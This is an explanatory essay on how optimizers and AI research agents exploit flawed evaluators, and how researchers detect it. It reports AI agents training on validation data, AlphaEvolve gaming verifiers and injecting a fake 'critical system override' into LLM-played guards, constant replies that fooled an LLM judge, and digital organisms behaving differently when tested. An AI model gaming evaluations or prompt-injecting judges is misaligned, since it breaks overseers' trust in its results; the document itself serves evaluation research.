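### When research agents reuse one validation set

Automated research agents usually compare candidates on a validation set, a fixed collection of examples kept out of the training data. An agent changes a program or a prompt, keeps the change if the validation score rises, and repeats, sometimes hundreds of times. Each comparison is another chance to keep a change that happens to suit those particular examples.

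Hu and Tang measured the effect in a preregistered study. When their loops reused the same 16 questions throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Two existing prompt optimizers also overstated their gains when they had 16 validation questions, GEPA by up to 26 points and MIPROv2 by up to 7.

In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out questions, most rewrites did harm. After the first round, only 4% to 39% improved on the current instruction. A loop that keeps every rewrite that scores higher will accept some of the harmful ones and record them as progress. If a rewrite lowers true accuracy by one standard error of the comparison, it will still beat the old version about 16% of the time, and its apparent improvement in those cases will average half a standard error.

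The risk grows late in a run, when real improvements get harder to find. *Rehearse* (2026) analyzes logs from AI agents that were trying to improve machine learning systems. In the first two iterations, 70% of changes raised the score, and those that did raised it by 3.6% on average. From the sixth iteration on, the figures were 43% and 0.3%. *Regimes* (2026) describes a run that made real gains and then accepted two more changes that were no better than coin flips, which left a net gain of only 0.01. Google DeepMind staff noticed something similar in AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs. Its scores can creep up by chance without any real progress, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

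Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran Claude-based research agents on eight datasets, most with validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. The agents saw only their scores, and their validation and held-out results stayed close over as many as several hundred iterations. The larger validation sets probably explain much of the contrast with Hu and Tang. For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, the standard error is 10 points with 16 questions and about 0.6 points with 5,000.

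Giving the agent less information also limits how far it can overfit. In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the agents only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. Over 50 submissions with seven improvements, up to the last improvement, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers. The agent could therefore have arrived at no more than 14 million different models. If *N* models are scored on *n* examples, then with probability 1 − δ no model's accuracy is further from the truth than

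√(ln(2*N*/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

With *n* = 5,000 and the small δ the team chose, this comes to 4.7 points. With 16 examples it would be 83 points, which rules out almost nothing. The restricted agents did at least as well on held-out data as those that saw full scores.

The agents did overfit when the team gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. The team then summarized each strategy in at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had no access to the validation data. The new agent failed to reproduce any of the 38 inflated results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents working on recordings of Quran recitation.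 One of them memorized the rows of data that determined its score, even without such an instruction.

Some gaps between validation and test scores have causes other than overfitting. In a 2025 study of agents entering Kaggle machine learning competitions, researchers found that picking each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that difference is due to the optimizer's curse, because picking by test score favors entries with lucky test scores.

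Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested whether noisy evaluation could explain the overfitting seen in earlier work. They used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. They hid the labels in the last two parts from the agents and used the same split for every candidate. The agents improved with longer searches rather than getting worse, beating 81.5% of competitors on average after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. The team concluded that the earlier overfitting had come from noisy evaluation, not memorized data. When the data split changes from one candidate to the next, for instance, a weaker program can win because its split was easier.

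### Exploits that survive every fresh sample

Testing on fresh data exposes an agent that has memorized validation answers, because those answers are useless on new examples, but it doesn't expose an exploit that works on every sample. Cheney's soft robots would vibrate across the ground from any starting position, since every run uses the same long time step. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returned its input unchanged, would pass on any number of new inputs if the benchmark still generated no negative numbers.

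In the sum *S* = *V* + *F* + *E*, averaging more fresh scores brings *E* closer to zero but doesn't change *F*. Suppose a candidate has a true value of 50 and gains 12 points from a flaw in the evaluator. A hundred fresh runs, each with a standard deviation of 5, will give an average close to 62 with a standard error of 0.5. The lucky winner with 62.5 would have fallen back to about 50, so this test clearly separates the two candidates. But no number of runs can separate the exploit from a candidate whose true value is 62 unless the evaluator changes.

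## Scoring the result again under a changed or independent evaluator

Researchers have to change the evaluator to remove the points that a candidate gained from a flaw in it. In a perturbation test, they score a finished candidate again after changing a detail that should not matter, such as the length of a simulator's time step. The outsiders did this when they ran Sakana's kernel before PyTorch instead of after it. Researchers can also replace the whole evaluator with an independent one, such as a second simulator, exact arithmetic, or the real game that a simulator imitates.

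### How the test works

The candidate has to stay unchanged when researchers score it again. If it keeps learning, it can adapt to the new evaluator, and the second score then measures a different solution. The first score, from the original evaluator, should come from a fresh run, not from the run that led researchers to select the candidate.

In the sum *S* = *V* + *F* + *E*, the ideal change removes *F* and leaves *V* alone, so that the drop in score equals the flaw's contribution. Few changes are that clean. Most also make the task a little harder or easier, so the researcher puts some ordinary solutions through the same change and subtracts their average loss:

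flaw's contribution ≈ (old score − new score) − average loss of ordinary solutions

Suppose the earlier candidate, which has a true value of 50 and gains 12 points from a flaw, drops from 62 to 45 when the evaluator is changed, while ordinary solutions lose 5 points. The flaw's estimated contribution is 17 − 5 = 12 points. Without the ordinary solutions for comparison, the researcher would have attributed all 17 points to the flaw.

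### Finer time steps

Karl Sims's simulated swimmers, which reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts, show what a good change to the evaluator looks like. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator used Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate motion, which updates positions and speeds as if speed and force stayed constant during each time step. This worked well for typical movements but not for very fast ones.

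The error is easy to calculate for a limb that swings without friction, like a weight on a spring. Its true energy never changes, but Euler's method multiplies it by 1 + (*ωh*)² at every step, where *h* is the length of the step in seconds and *ω* is 2π times the number of swings per second. With a step of a thousandth of a second, a limb that swings once a second gains 4% in energy every second, while one that twitches ten times a second ends the first second with about 51 times its starting energy. With a step ten times shorter, the slow limb gains 0.4% and the fast one 48%. Rerunning the creatures with the shorter step would therefore remove nearly all the energy that a twitching swimmer gains from the error and hardly affect a slow one. A more accurate integrator, which estimates the forces at several points within each step, has the same effect and needs fewer steps.

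A shorter time step should also stop Cheney's vibrating soft robots, but it may not help with another of Sims's exploits. Some of his jumping creatures knocked the corners of two of their body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. A researcher might need a second physics engine with separately written collision code to expose this error.

Sims tried to evolve creatures that moved across land, and scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some turned somersaults to get farther. Changing the physics would not have exposed the problem, because real towers fall over too and would have scored well even in a perfect simulator. The flaw was in the scoring rule, so Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

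### Unreliable controls in Atari games

Researchers often test game-playing agents in the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs dozens of Atari 2600 games. The console had no source of randomness, so the same sequence of joystick moves always produces the same game. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorizing moves, without responding to the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with an algorithm they call the Brute. It stores the sequences of actions it has tried, replays the best one, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The team then introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new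 one.

On average, a new action then takes effect a third of a frame late, or about 6 milliseconds, which hardly matters to a player that reacts to the screen. But the chance that 20 new actions all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, and after one late move the rest of a memorized sequence may no longer match the state of the game.

In Space Invaders, the Brute's average score fell from 1,432 to 148. DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen, rose from 673 to 687, and Sarsa(λ), a simpler learning method, fell from 723 to 583. The Brute lost between 62% and 96% of its score in four of the five games tested, and it had barely scored in the fifth to begin with. Neither DQN nor Sarsa(λ) lost more than 20% in any game.

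The team retrained each method with sticky actions instead of testing frozen players, so this was not quite a perturbation test. The Brute could therefore adapt, and a frozen sequence of moves would probably have done at least as badly. Later researchers adopted sticky actions, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used the same 25% in all its experiments. Machado's team also added alternative modes and difficulty levels to the platform, so researchers could test an agent on a slightly different version of the same game.

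### A learned copy of Doom

Sometimes the evaluator is a neural network. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one to imitate a level of the video game Doom, using recordings of 10,000 games played at random. In the level, monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, whose score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside the learned copy.

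In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller could move to make it disappear. The real game doesn't have this weakness, but the copy was only an approximation of it. The controller could also read the copy's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to a game engine's memory.

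Running the frozen controller in the real game exposed the problem. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers with the copy at several values of "temperature", which controls how random the copy's predictions are, and tested each controller in 100 games on the real Doom level.

| Temperature of the copy | Average score in the copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
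| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with the best scores in the copy had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10 the monsters in the copy never fired, so a nearly perfect score took no skill, even at exploiting the copy. At 1.15 the controller scored higher in the real game than in training, because the fireballs in the copy moved more erratically than real ones. The real game was therefore easier than the copy for a controller that could dodge, which makes the first two controllers' drop in score even stronger evidence against them.

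### Exact arithmetic in mathematics

Mathematicians can often replace an approximate evaluator with an exact one. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, most of which involve constructing an object with an extreme property. It improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AlphaEvolve also exploited several of the team's verifiers, the programs that score each construction.

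The team's first problem concerned how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The verifier estimated areas under curves numerically, which works for reasonably smooth functions. AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular function for which the estimate was wrong, giving it an impossibly high score. The team say they would now allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, whose areas a computer can find by adding up rectangles.

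Other errors come from rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with about 16 significant digits, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0. A similar error can give a function the wrong sign when large terms nearly cancel. That mattered in two problems related to sphere packing, where the verifier had to find the last point at which a function changes sign. For one, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast but "leaky" floating-point verifier with a slower one that used exact fractions. For the other, they found they needed exact fractions and extra digits.

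A verifier can also miss what happens between the points it checks. In another problem, AlphaEvolve searched for polynomials whose size stays as even as possible around a circle. To save time, the verifier measured each polynomial at a limited number of points, so it could have missed a narrow peak or dip between them. After the search, the team measured the polynomials again at more points.

In a problem about infinite cylinders that must all touch one another, the team worried that AlphaEvolve might exploit rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders, so they required every contact to lie inside a cube 100 units wide. AlphaEvolve got the total squared error in the distances down to about 10⁻²³ with seven cylinders, but never below 0.003 with eight. The error for seven is not zero, but mathematicians have techniques for proving that an exact solution lies close to such an approximate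 one. The team relied on a proof of this kind when AlphaEvolve raised the number of spheres known to fit around a central sphere in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

A stricter evaluator usually lowers a score somewhat even when the result is real. AlphaEvolve designed a three-dimensional "sofa", the largest object it could find that fits around two corners in a corridor. The team estimated its volume at 1.84 and proved that it was at least 1.81. The best earlier design had an estimated volume of about 1.77, so the new one is larger even by the stricter figure.

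In one experiment, an independent evaluator would have reversed the ranking. Georgiev and colleagues made up a logic puzzle in which three guards stand in front of doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one answers truthfully only when the question is about the prize behind door A. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked two yes-or-no questions and then chose a door. Cheap language models played the guards.

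AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards obey their rules. The strategy averaged only $83 because the models playing the guards got confused by questions of the form "If I were to ask you…, would you answer yes?" After many rewrites, AlphaEvolve reached $110 with a message that announced a critical system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth. A few lines of code could have applied the guards' rules exactly. With that evaluator, the logical strategy would have earned $110 and the override would have failed, because the lying guard would have lied regardless of the message.

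### Real solutions that break and exploits that survive

A large drop in score after a small change is evidence of an exploit, but some real solutions also work only under narrow conditions. One example is an evolved electronic circuit that worked only near the temperature at which it evolved. Another comes from a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, which asks for the smallest number of rectangles that can cover an *n* × *n* grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. An obvious method uses 2*n* − 2 rectangles, or 70 for a 36 × 36 grid, where the true minimum is 45.

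Georgiev and colleagues scored AlphaEvolve's programs only on grids whose size is a perfect square, such as 25, 36 or 49. AlphaEvolve found programs that gave the best possible tiling for all of these, but one that they tested on other sizes performed inconsistently. If a program fails when the grid changes from 36 to 37, it doesn't solve the general problem. That doesn't mean it cheated, because its tiling for 36 is correct, as anyone can confirm by counting the rectangles.

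The reverse error, accepting an exploit as genuine, can happen when both evaluators share the flaw. In another of the team's problems, AlphaEvolve had to find how few triangles a network can have for a given number of links, and the answer is a known curve. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 points, and the verifier joined them with straight lines and scored the area underneath, where smaller was better. Because parts of the true curve bulge upwards, lines between well-chosen points cut below it, so AlphaEvolve scored better than the true curve. Exact arithmetic, or a second verifier that also used straight lines, would have given the same score. The team had to replace the lines with bounds that hold for every network.

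Testing over a wider range may not help either. AlphaEvolve looked for sets of numbers that produce few different sums and products in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. For primes near a billion, it slightly beat the growth rate of the best known general construction. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that this advantage was an artefact of the sets' small size and would become negligible for very large sets. The effect depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the set's size, which rises only from about 2.3 for the roughly 30,000 numbers in each set to about 5.4 for a set of 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. No computer could test a set large enough to make the advantage disappear, so the team had to analyse how the construction worked.

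Which change researchers make affects both kinds of error. Machado and colleagues discuss a weaker alternative to sticky actions, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of steps at the start of the game. After that, the game is as predictable as before, and in the game Freeway the delay has no effect. Methods like the Brute still do well, so researchers who rely on this change will miss exploits.

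They also discuss replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, but this can cause false alarms. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life if it goes over the edge, so a single random hop can end a life however well the agent plays. Sticky actions are gentler because an agent that sees the edge coming can stop pressing the joystick in time. The Doom experiment had a similar trade-off. A low temperature let the controllers exploit the copy, and a very high one would have made the copy too difficult for them to learn anything.

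How much a failed test should count also depends on how common exploits are. Suppose a change to the evaluator makes 90% of exploits and 10% of genuine discoveries fail. If half of all surprising results are exploits, a result that fails has a 90% chance of being an exploit. If only a tenth are exploits, the chance is 50%.

### The organisms that played dead

All this assumes that a candidate behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. Charles Ofria encountered a case where that assumption failed while working with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete inside a computer. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study a different advantage, robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to block every mutation that raised the replication rate.

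According to Lehman and colleagues, he made the system pause at each mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest. This should have stopped replication rates from rising, and at first it did, but later they began to rise again.

Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognize these inputs and stop replicating when they received them. The test recorded no replication, so the system let the mutants through, and back in the population they replicated faster than their parents. Any mutation that happened to stop replication in the test would protect other mutations that increased it elsewhere, so the organisms didn't need to understand what they were doing.

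Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. That helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms now used the randomness to perform the helpful tasks only part of the time. If an organism performs them with probability *p*, it passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and then replicates faster in the population with probability *p*. The chance of both, *p*(1 − *p*), is highest when *p* is one half, and a quarter of such mutants then pass the test and replicate faster.

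Testing each mutant several times would have made the test harder to get through. An organism that performed the tasks half the time would get through ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts. One that performed them a tenth of the time would still get through 35% of the time, though it would gain less from the tasks. Ofria instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent and, as the experiment ran, eliminated any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

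A check fails if the candidate can detect differences from normal use and respond to them, and giving both the same inputs removes only the most obvious difference. Ofria's test was also weak because it ran on every mutant. This made it part of the selection process, so the population evolved to pass it. The same can happen if researchers build a second simulator or a stricter verifier into the search. The optimizer then looks for candidates that do well on both evaluators, including any that exploit a flaw they share. Researchers who want an independent check therefore need to keep at least one evaluator out of the search and use it only on finished candidates.

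## Testing the evaluator with solutions that do nothing

A perturbation test needs a finished candidate, but researchers can test the evaluator before the search begins. They run it on null solutions, which clearly do not do the task, and check the scores. A null solution might output nothing, give the same answer to every question, act at random, take no action, or ignore its input.

The method works because researchers know a null solution's true value in advance. In the sum *S* = *V* + *F* + *E*, *V* is zero or the score expected from guessing, so the rest of the score comes from a flaw or from random error. For example, a null solution could have revealed the flaw in Karl Sims's measure of walking, because a tall simulated body with its motors switched off would have fallen over and scored well.

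### Three flaws in GenProg's tests

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software by breeding from the candidates that pass the most tests. People had written those tests with human programmers in mind, and Lehman and colleagues report three cases in which GenProg got around them. A different null solution would have exposed the flaw in the tests in each case.

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. This passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. Running the tests on a program that outputs nothing would have revealed the problem. If the researchers had then required a list of the right length, a list of zeros would still have passed. A sound test also has to check that the output contains exactly the numbers that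 went in.

An empty output would have exposed the flaw behind the deleted target files only if the researchers had scored it with those files missing. It would then have received full marks, whereas it would have scored badly, as it should, while the files existed.

In the third case, the scoring rule limited each program's processor time to stop runaway calculations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and never reached the limit, because a sleeping program does no computing. Testing the rule with a program that only sleeps would have revealed the flaw within minutes, and a limit on elapsed time would have fixed it.

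These null solutions are easy to think of once someone has explained the flaw. Most researchers would think to try an empty output, but fewer would try removing the evaluator's own files.

### What score should cause alarm

If doing nothing cannot be a correct solution to a task, the evaluator should give it a score of zero. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) include this rule in a checklist for people who build benchmarks for AI agents, published in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. They recommend testing every task with an agent that gives only empty responses, and treating any task on which it scores above zero as flawed.

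An evaluator that rejects everything would also give a do-nothing solution zero, so researchers need to score a correct solution as well. In *Anchor* (2026), replaying a known solution earned full marks on all 300 tasks in business software, and doing nothing earned zero on all of them. The do-nothing run catches tasks that are already solved at the start and scoring rules that accidentally accept missing work.

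A guesser gets some multiple-choice questions right. With *m* options per question, a guesser's expected accuracy is *p* = 1/*m*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) over *n* questions. For 100 questions with two options each, the expected accuracy is 50% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that this level is too low when researchers report the best of several attempts. The fair comparison is with the best of the same number of guessers. If *F*(*k*) is the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* answers right, the probability that the best of *t* guessers does so is *F*(*k*)^*t*. On the 100 two-option questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. A single guesser has about a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right. The chance that at least one guesser does so is 25%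 with ten guessers and nearly 100% with 200.

Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts on each of 16 tasks with six small language models. In 255 of 288 experiments, the best prompt beat the usual chance level. In 56 of those 255, it did not beat the best of an equal number of random guessers.

A null solution can often do better than random guessing. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) reports an attempt to predict people's answers to six survey questions from photographs of where they eat. The new model was right 40.1% of the time, nearly twice as often as random guessing (20.5%) but only 6.1 percentage points more often than always giving the most common answer (34.0%). Always giving the most common answer also beat the model on two of the six questions.

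The best null solution also depends on the measure. Suppose a tenth of patients have a disease. Labeling every patient healthy is 90% accurate but scores zero on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. Labeling every patient ill is only 10% accurate but has an F1 of 0.18. In *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) proved that a method called the Dutch Draw gives the best score a yes-or-no classifier can get without using its input, for any measure that doesn't depend on the order of the cases.

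When no formula exists, researchers can score many random candidates. *Worse than Random* (2026) does this for methods that choose which columns of a dataset to keep. On one quality measure, the best and worst random choices differed by up to about 0.2, so a single random run would have been a poor baseline. On some datasets, almost any choice of columns did about as well as possible, so a high score there is very little evidence that a method is good.

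### Agents that do nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a flaw in τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service. 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark counted these as successes if the booking database was unchanged at the end. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

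A good agent should refuse an impossible request and leave the database unchanged, so the scoring rule had some logic. But it gave the same score to an agent that had read the ticket conditions and refused as to one that had done nothing.

The result also doesn't show that the GPT-4o agent gamed the benchmark. For every 100 tasks, the GPT-4o agent passed 35, and the null agent passed the 38 impossible ones. If those 35 were all impossible tasks, the GPT-4o agent showed no more skill than the null agent, but if they were all possible, it solved more than half of the 62 that required some action. Researchers can see which kind it passed by reporting scores for possible and impossible tasks separately.

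Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks with their own checklist. In seven, a passing score did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, used a language model as the judge for some tasks. When the correct answer was "N/A", the judge accepted an empty reply.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026) audited the official scoring programs of six benchmarks and still found similar flaws. One benchmark was τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where 23 of the 146 airline and banking tasks gave full marks for doing nothing. Doing nothing never passed on 72 tasks from two other benchmarks, which cover command-line and scientific work.

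An evaluator can pass the null test and still check too little. The team also tested near-misses, which they made by removing one step from a correct solution or slightly changing one value. On another 33 τ²-bench tasks, the scoring program rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss. On average, it caught only 53% of the near-misses on those tasks. The team considered the hand-written checks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the strongest they examined. Even so, on 36 of 106 tasks, a correct solution still got full marks after a block of its changes was removed.

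A flawed evaluator might well fail an empty submission but pass a different null solution. One task in Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark in the audit, involves matching transactions to customers. Zhang and colleagues got full marks by assigning every transaction to "unknown customer", because the scoring program compared only five totals. On a survival analysis task, they passed with random numbers in place of the survival times.

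Wang and colleagues went further and had an AI agent search ten popular benchmarks for exploits. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. It most often exploited scoring programs that shared an environment with the agent or relied on files the agent could change. Testing with an agent that does nothing would not expose either weakness.

### Answering without the input

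Researchers can also use a capable model as a null solution by withholding its input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six visual-understanding benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. They often described the missing image in detail and then reasoned from the description.

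The team then trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. Evolved neural networks have similarly exploited patterns to score well while ignoring most of their input.

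These results show that the benchmarks are weak tests of vision, but not that the leading models ignore images when they have them. A model might be able to answer a question with or without the image, so the difference between its scores in the two cases is more informative. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that having the image raised scores by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points across ten subject areas. Without the image, 46.1% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of five models, though that figure overstates what any single model could do.

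The wording of the prompt also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when the question implied there was an image. Researchers who use only the first prompt will underestimate how much of a benchmark a model can answer from the text alone.

### A constant answer that beat the leaderboard

A low null score rules out only the null solutions that researchers tried. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, using AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, language models answer 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and picks the better one. The team submitted "null models", programs that give the same reply, such as "Pick me!", to every instruction. A person would not prefer such a reply to a real answer.

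The first replies praised themselves or told the judge to choose them, and won less than 1% of the comparisons, so stopping there would have made the judge seem hard to fool. Zheng and colleagues then wrote a constant reply that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, which confused the judge about which text it was comparing. It had a win rate of 76.8% after the benchmark's standard correction for length. Adding a better opening, found by automated search, raised the rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard at the time.

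The team developed the opening on a different, public set of instructions, so they did not need the benchmark's own 805. They also built separate constant replies for two other benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, and each scored higher than the best verified model on its benchmark.

The judge was a 2023 model, so the numbers are weak evidence of how easily one could fool a current judge. But the gap between 1% and 86.5% shows how much the score depends on the choice of null solution. A researcher may write a few dozen by hand, while an optimizer can try thousands and follow up any that score slightly better than the rest.

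A judge model may also be inconsistent, so a null solution that fails once might pass the next time. When Zhang and colleagues gave the MCP-Atlas benchmark's judge the same answers twice, it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks. With a judge like that, researchers should run each null solution several times.

### Looking for flaws before a long run

Google DeepMind added a preventive check to the interface for AlphaEvolve. A full AlphaEvolve experiment can take days and thousands of calls to language models, so a flaw in the evaluator can waste a lot of computing. Bäuerle and colleagues describe an assistant that turns the user's description of a problem into a starting program and an evaluation function. The user then runs both in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and looks at the scores and pictures they produce. The starting program is usually a naive solution, so its score gives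 a rough baseline. The user could also run a null solution in the same sandbox with almost no extra computing.

During this stage, a second AI system, the critique agent, scans the set-up for known flaws. Its instructions list patterns that led to exploits in the AlphaEvolve team's earlier work, so the agent can flag a flaw that no null solution would trigger, as long as the team has seen a similar one before.

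Bäuerle and colleagues gave the interface to 11 mathematicians for three months to see how people outside the company would use it. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose themselves. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks and studied their messages and experiment records.

The critique agent identified common exploits before the search started, and users said it helped them find flaws in their evaluation functions more quickly. Exploits were still common. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Another described a program that defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Testing the evaluator with an ordinary empty list would not have revealed that weakness, because the evaluator would have correctly reported its length as zero.

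The mathematicians got better results by starting with short runs, watching what AlphaEvolve did, and correcting the evaluator before they committed to a run of several days. The study had no comparison group working without the critique agent, so it can't show how many exploits the agent prevented. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tools were simple first versions with limited evidence that they work.

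## Watching the behaviour and reading the solution

Researchers watch what the winning candidate does, or read how it works, and then try to explain why it scores well. They don't have to guess at flaws in advance, as they do when choosing a null solution to try, because a candidate that depends on a flaw also demonstrates it. A null solution can reveal a flaw only if someone thinks of trying it.

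### Creatures that toppled instead of jumping

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues report that he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but a few were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground, so a motionless tower would score nothing.

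Some of the creatures that evolved under this rule were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times higher. Superb jumpers could have earned the same scores, but watching the creatures showed that they never jumped. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and as it somersaulted, the foot swung high into the air.

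A pole that stood still would have scored about zero, so testing a simple null solution would probably not have revealed this flaw. Once Krcah could describe the trick, he could see what was wrong with the scoring rule. A score based on whichever part of the body is lowest at each moment would be close to zero for a toppling creature.

### What experts and instruments add

Video isn't always necessary. Reading the dimensions of the evolved lens system was enough to reject it, because one lens was more than 20 metres thick.

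Other results look wrong only to a specialist. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the arrangement of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. He scored each arrangement with a standard criterion from geology, based on how the waves line up. Lehman and colleagues report that the very high scores delighted the team until an expert looked at the arrangements, which were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. The expert said nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could think of them as a solution.

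Very different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes, so an arrangement can match a recording well and still be wrong. The expert also knew what rock usually looks like, which the score left out. The expert's judgement that the arrangements were "unnatural" is good evidence against them, but it is weaker than the evidence against the lens, whose thickness anyone can measure. Go players made a similar judgement about Move 37. An expert's objection is stronger when it comes with a reason that others can check, like the mechanical strain on the coils in Lausanne.

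Some exploits are visible only with an instrument. Dharna and colleagues describe a circuit evolved to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. It earned a near-perfect score from an evaluator that sampled its output for only two milliseconds. When the researchers connected an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, they saw the frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was picking up radio waves from nearby computers.

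Dharna and colleagues also describe CycleGAN, a system of neural networks that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. Its training rewarded it for restoring the original photograph. The maps looked right, but they contained details of the photographs in a pattern too faint to see. One restored photograph had black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked plain grey. The system could not have placed the dots correctly from plain grey alone, so the map had to contain hidden information.

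### The symmetry in FunSearch's code

When an optimizer searches for programs that build a solution, researchers can read the program to see how it does so. FunSearch's work on the cap set problem is the best-known example. If *c*ₙ is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions, the capacity *C* is the least upper bound of *c*ₙ^(1/*n*) over all *n*. *C* is roughly the factor by which the largest cap set grows with each extra dimension.

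Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tried to raise the lower bound on *C* by looking for admissible sets, which are collections of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch evolved a function that gave every string a priority. A fixed program then added strings in order of priority, skipping any that broke the rules for admissible sets. For strings of length 12, this produced a full-size set of 792 strings and raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

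When the team read the function, they noticed that it used only the remainder of each position's number after division by 4. Among positions 0 to 11, for example, it grouped 0, 4 and 8 together, and 1, 5 and 9 together. Rotating the three entries within a group left a string's priority unchanged.

The finished set didn't have to share this symmetry, because two strings with the same priority can conflict, and the program then keeps whichever it reaches first. So the team checked the set itself and found that rotating the entries in any of the four groups turned every string in the set into a string also in the set.

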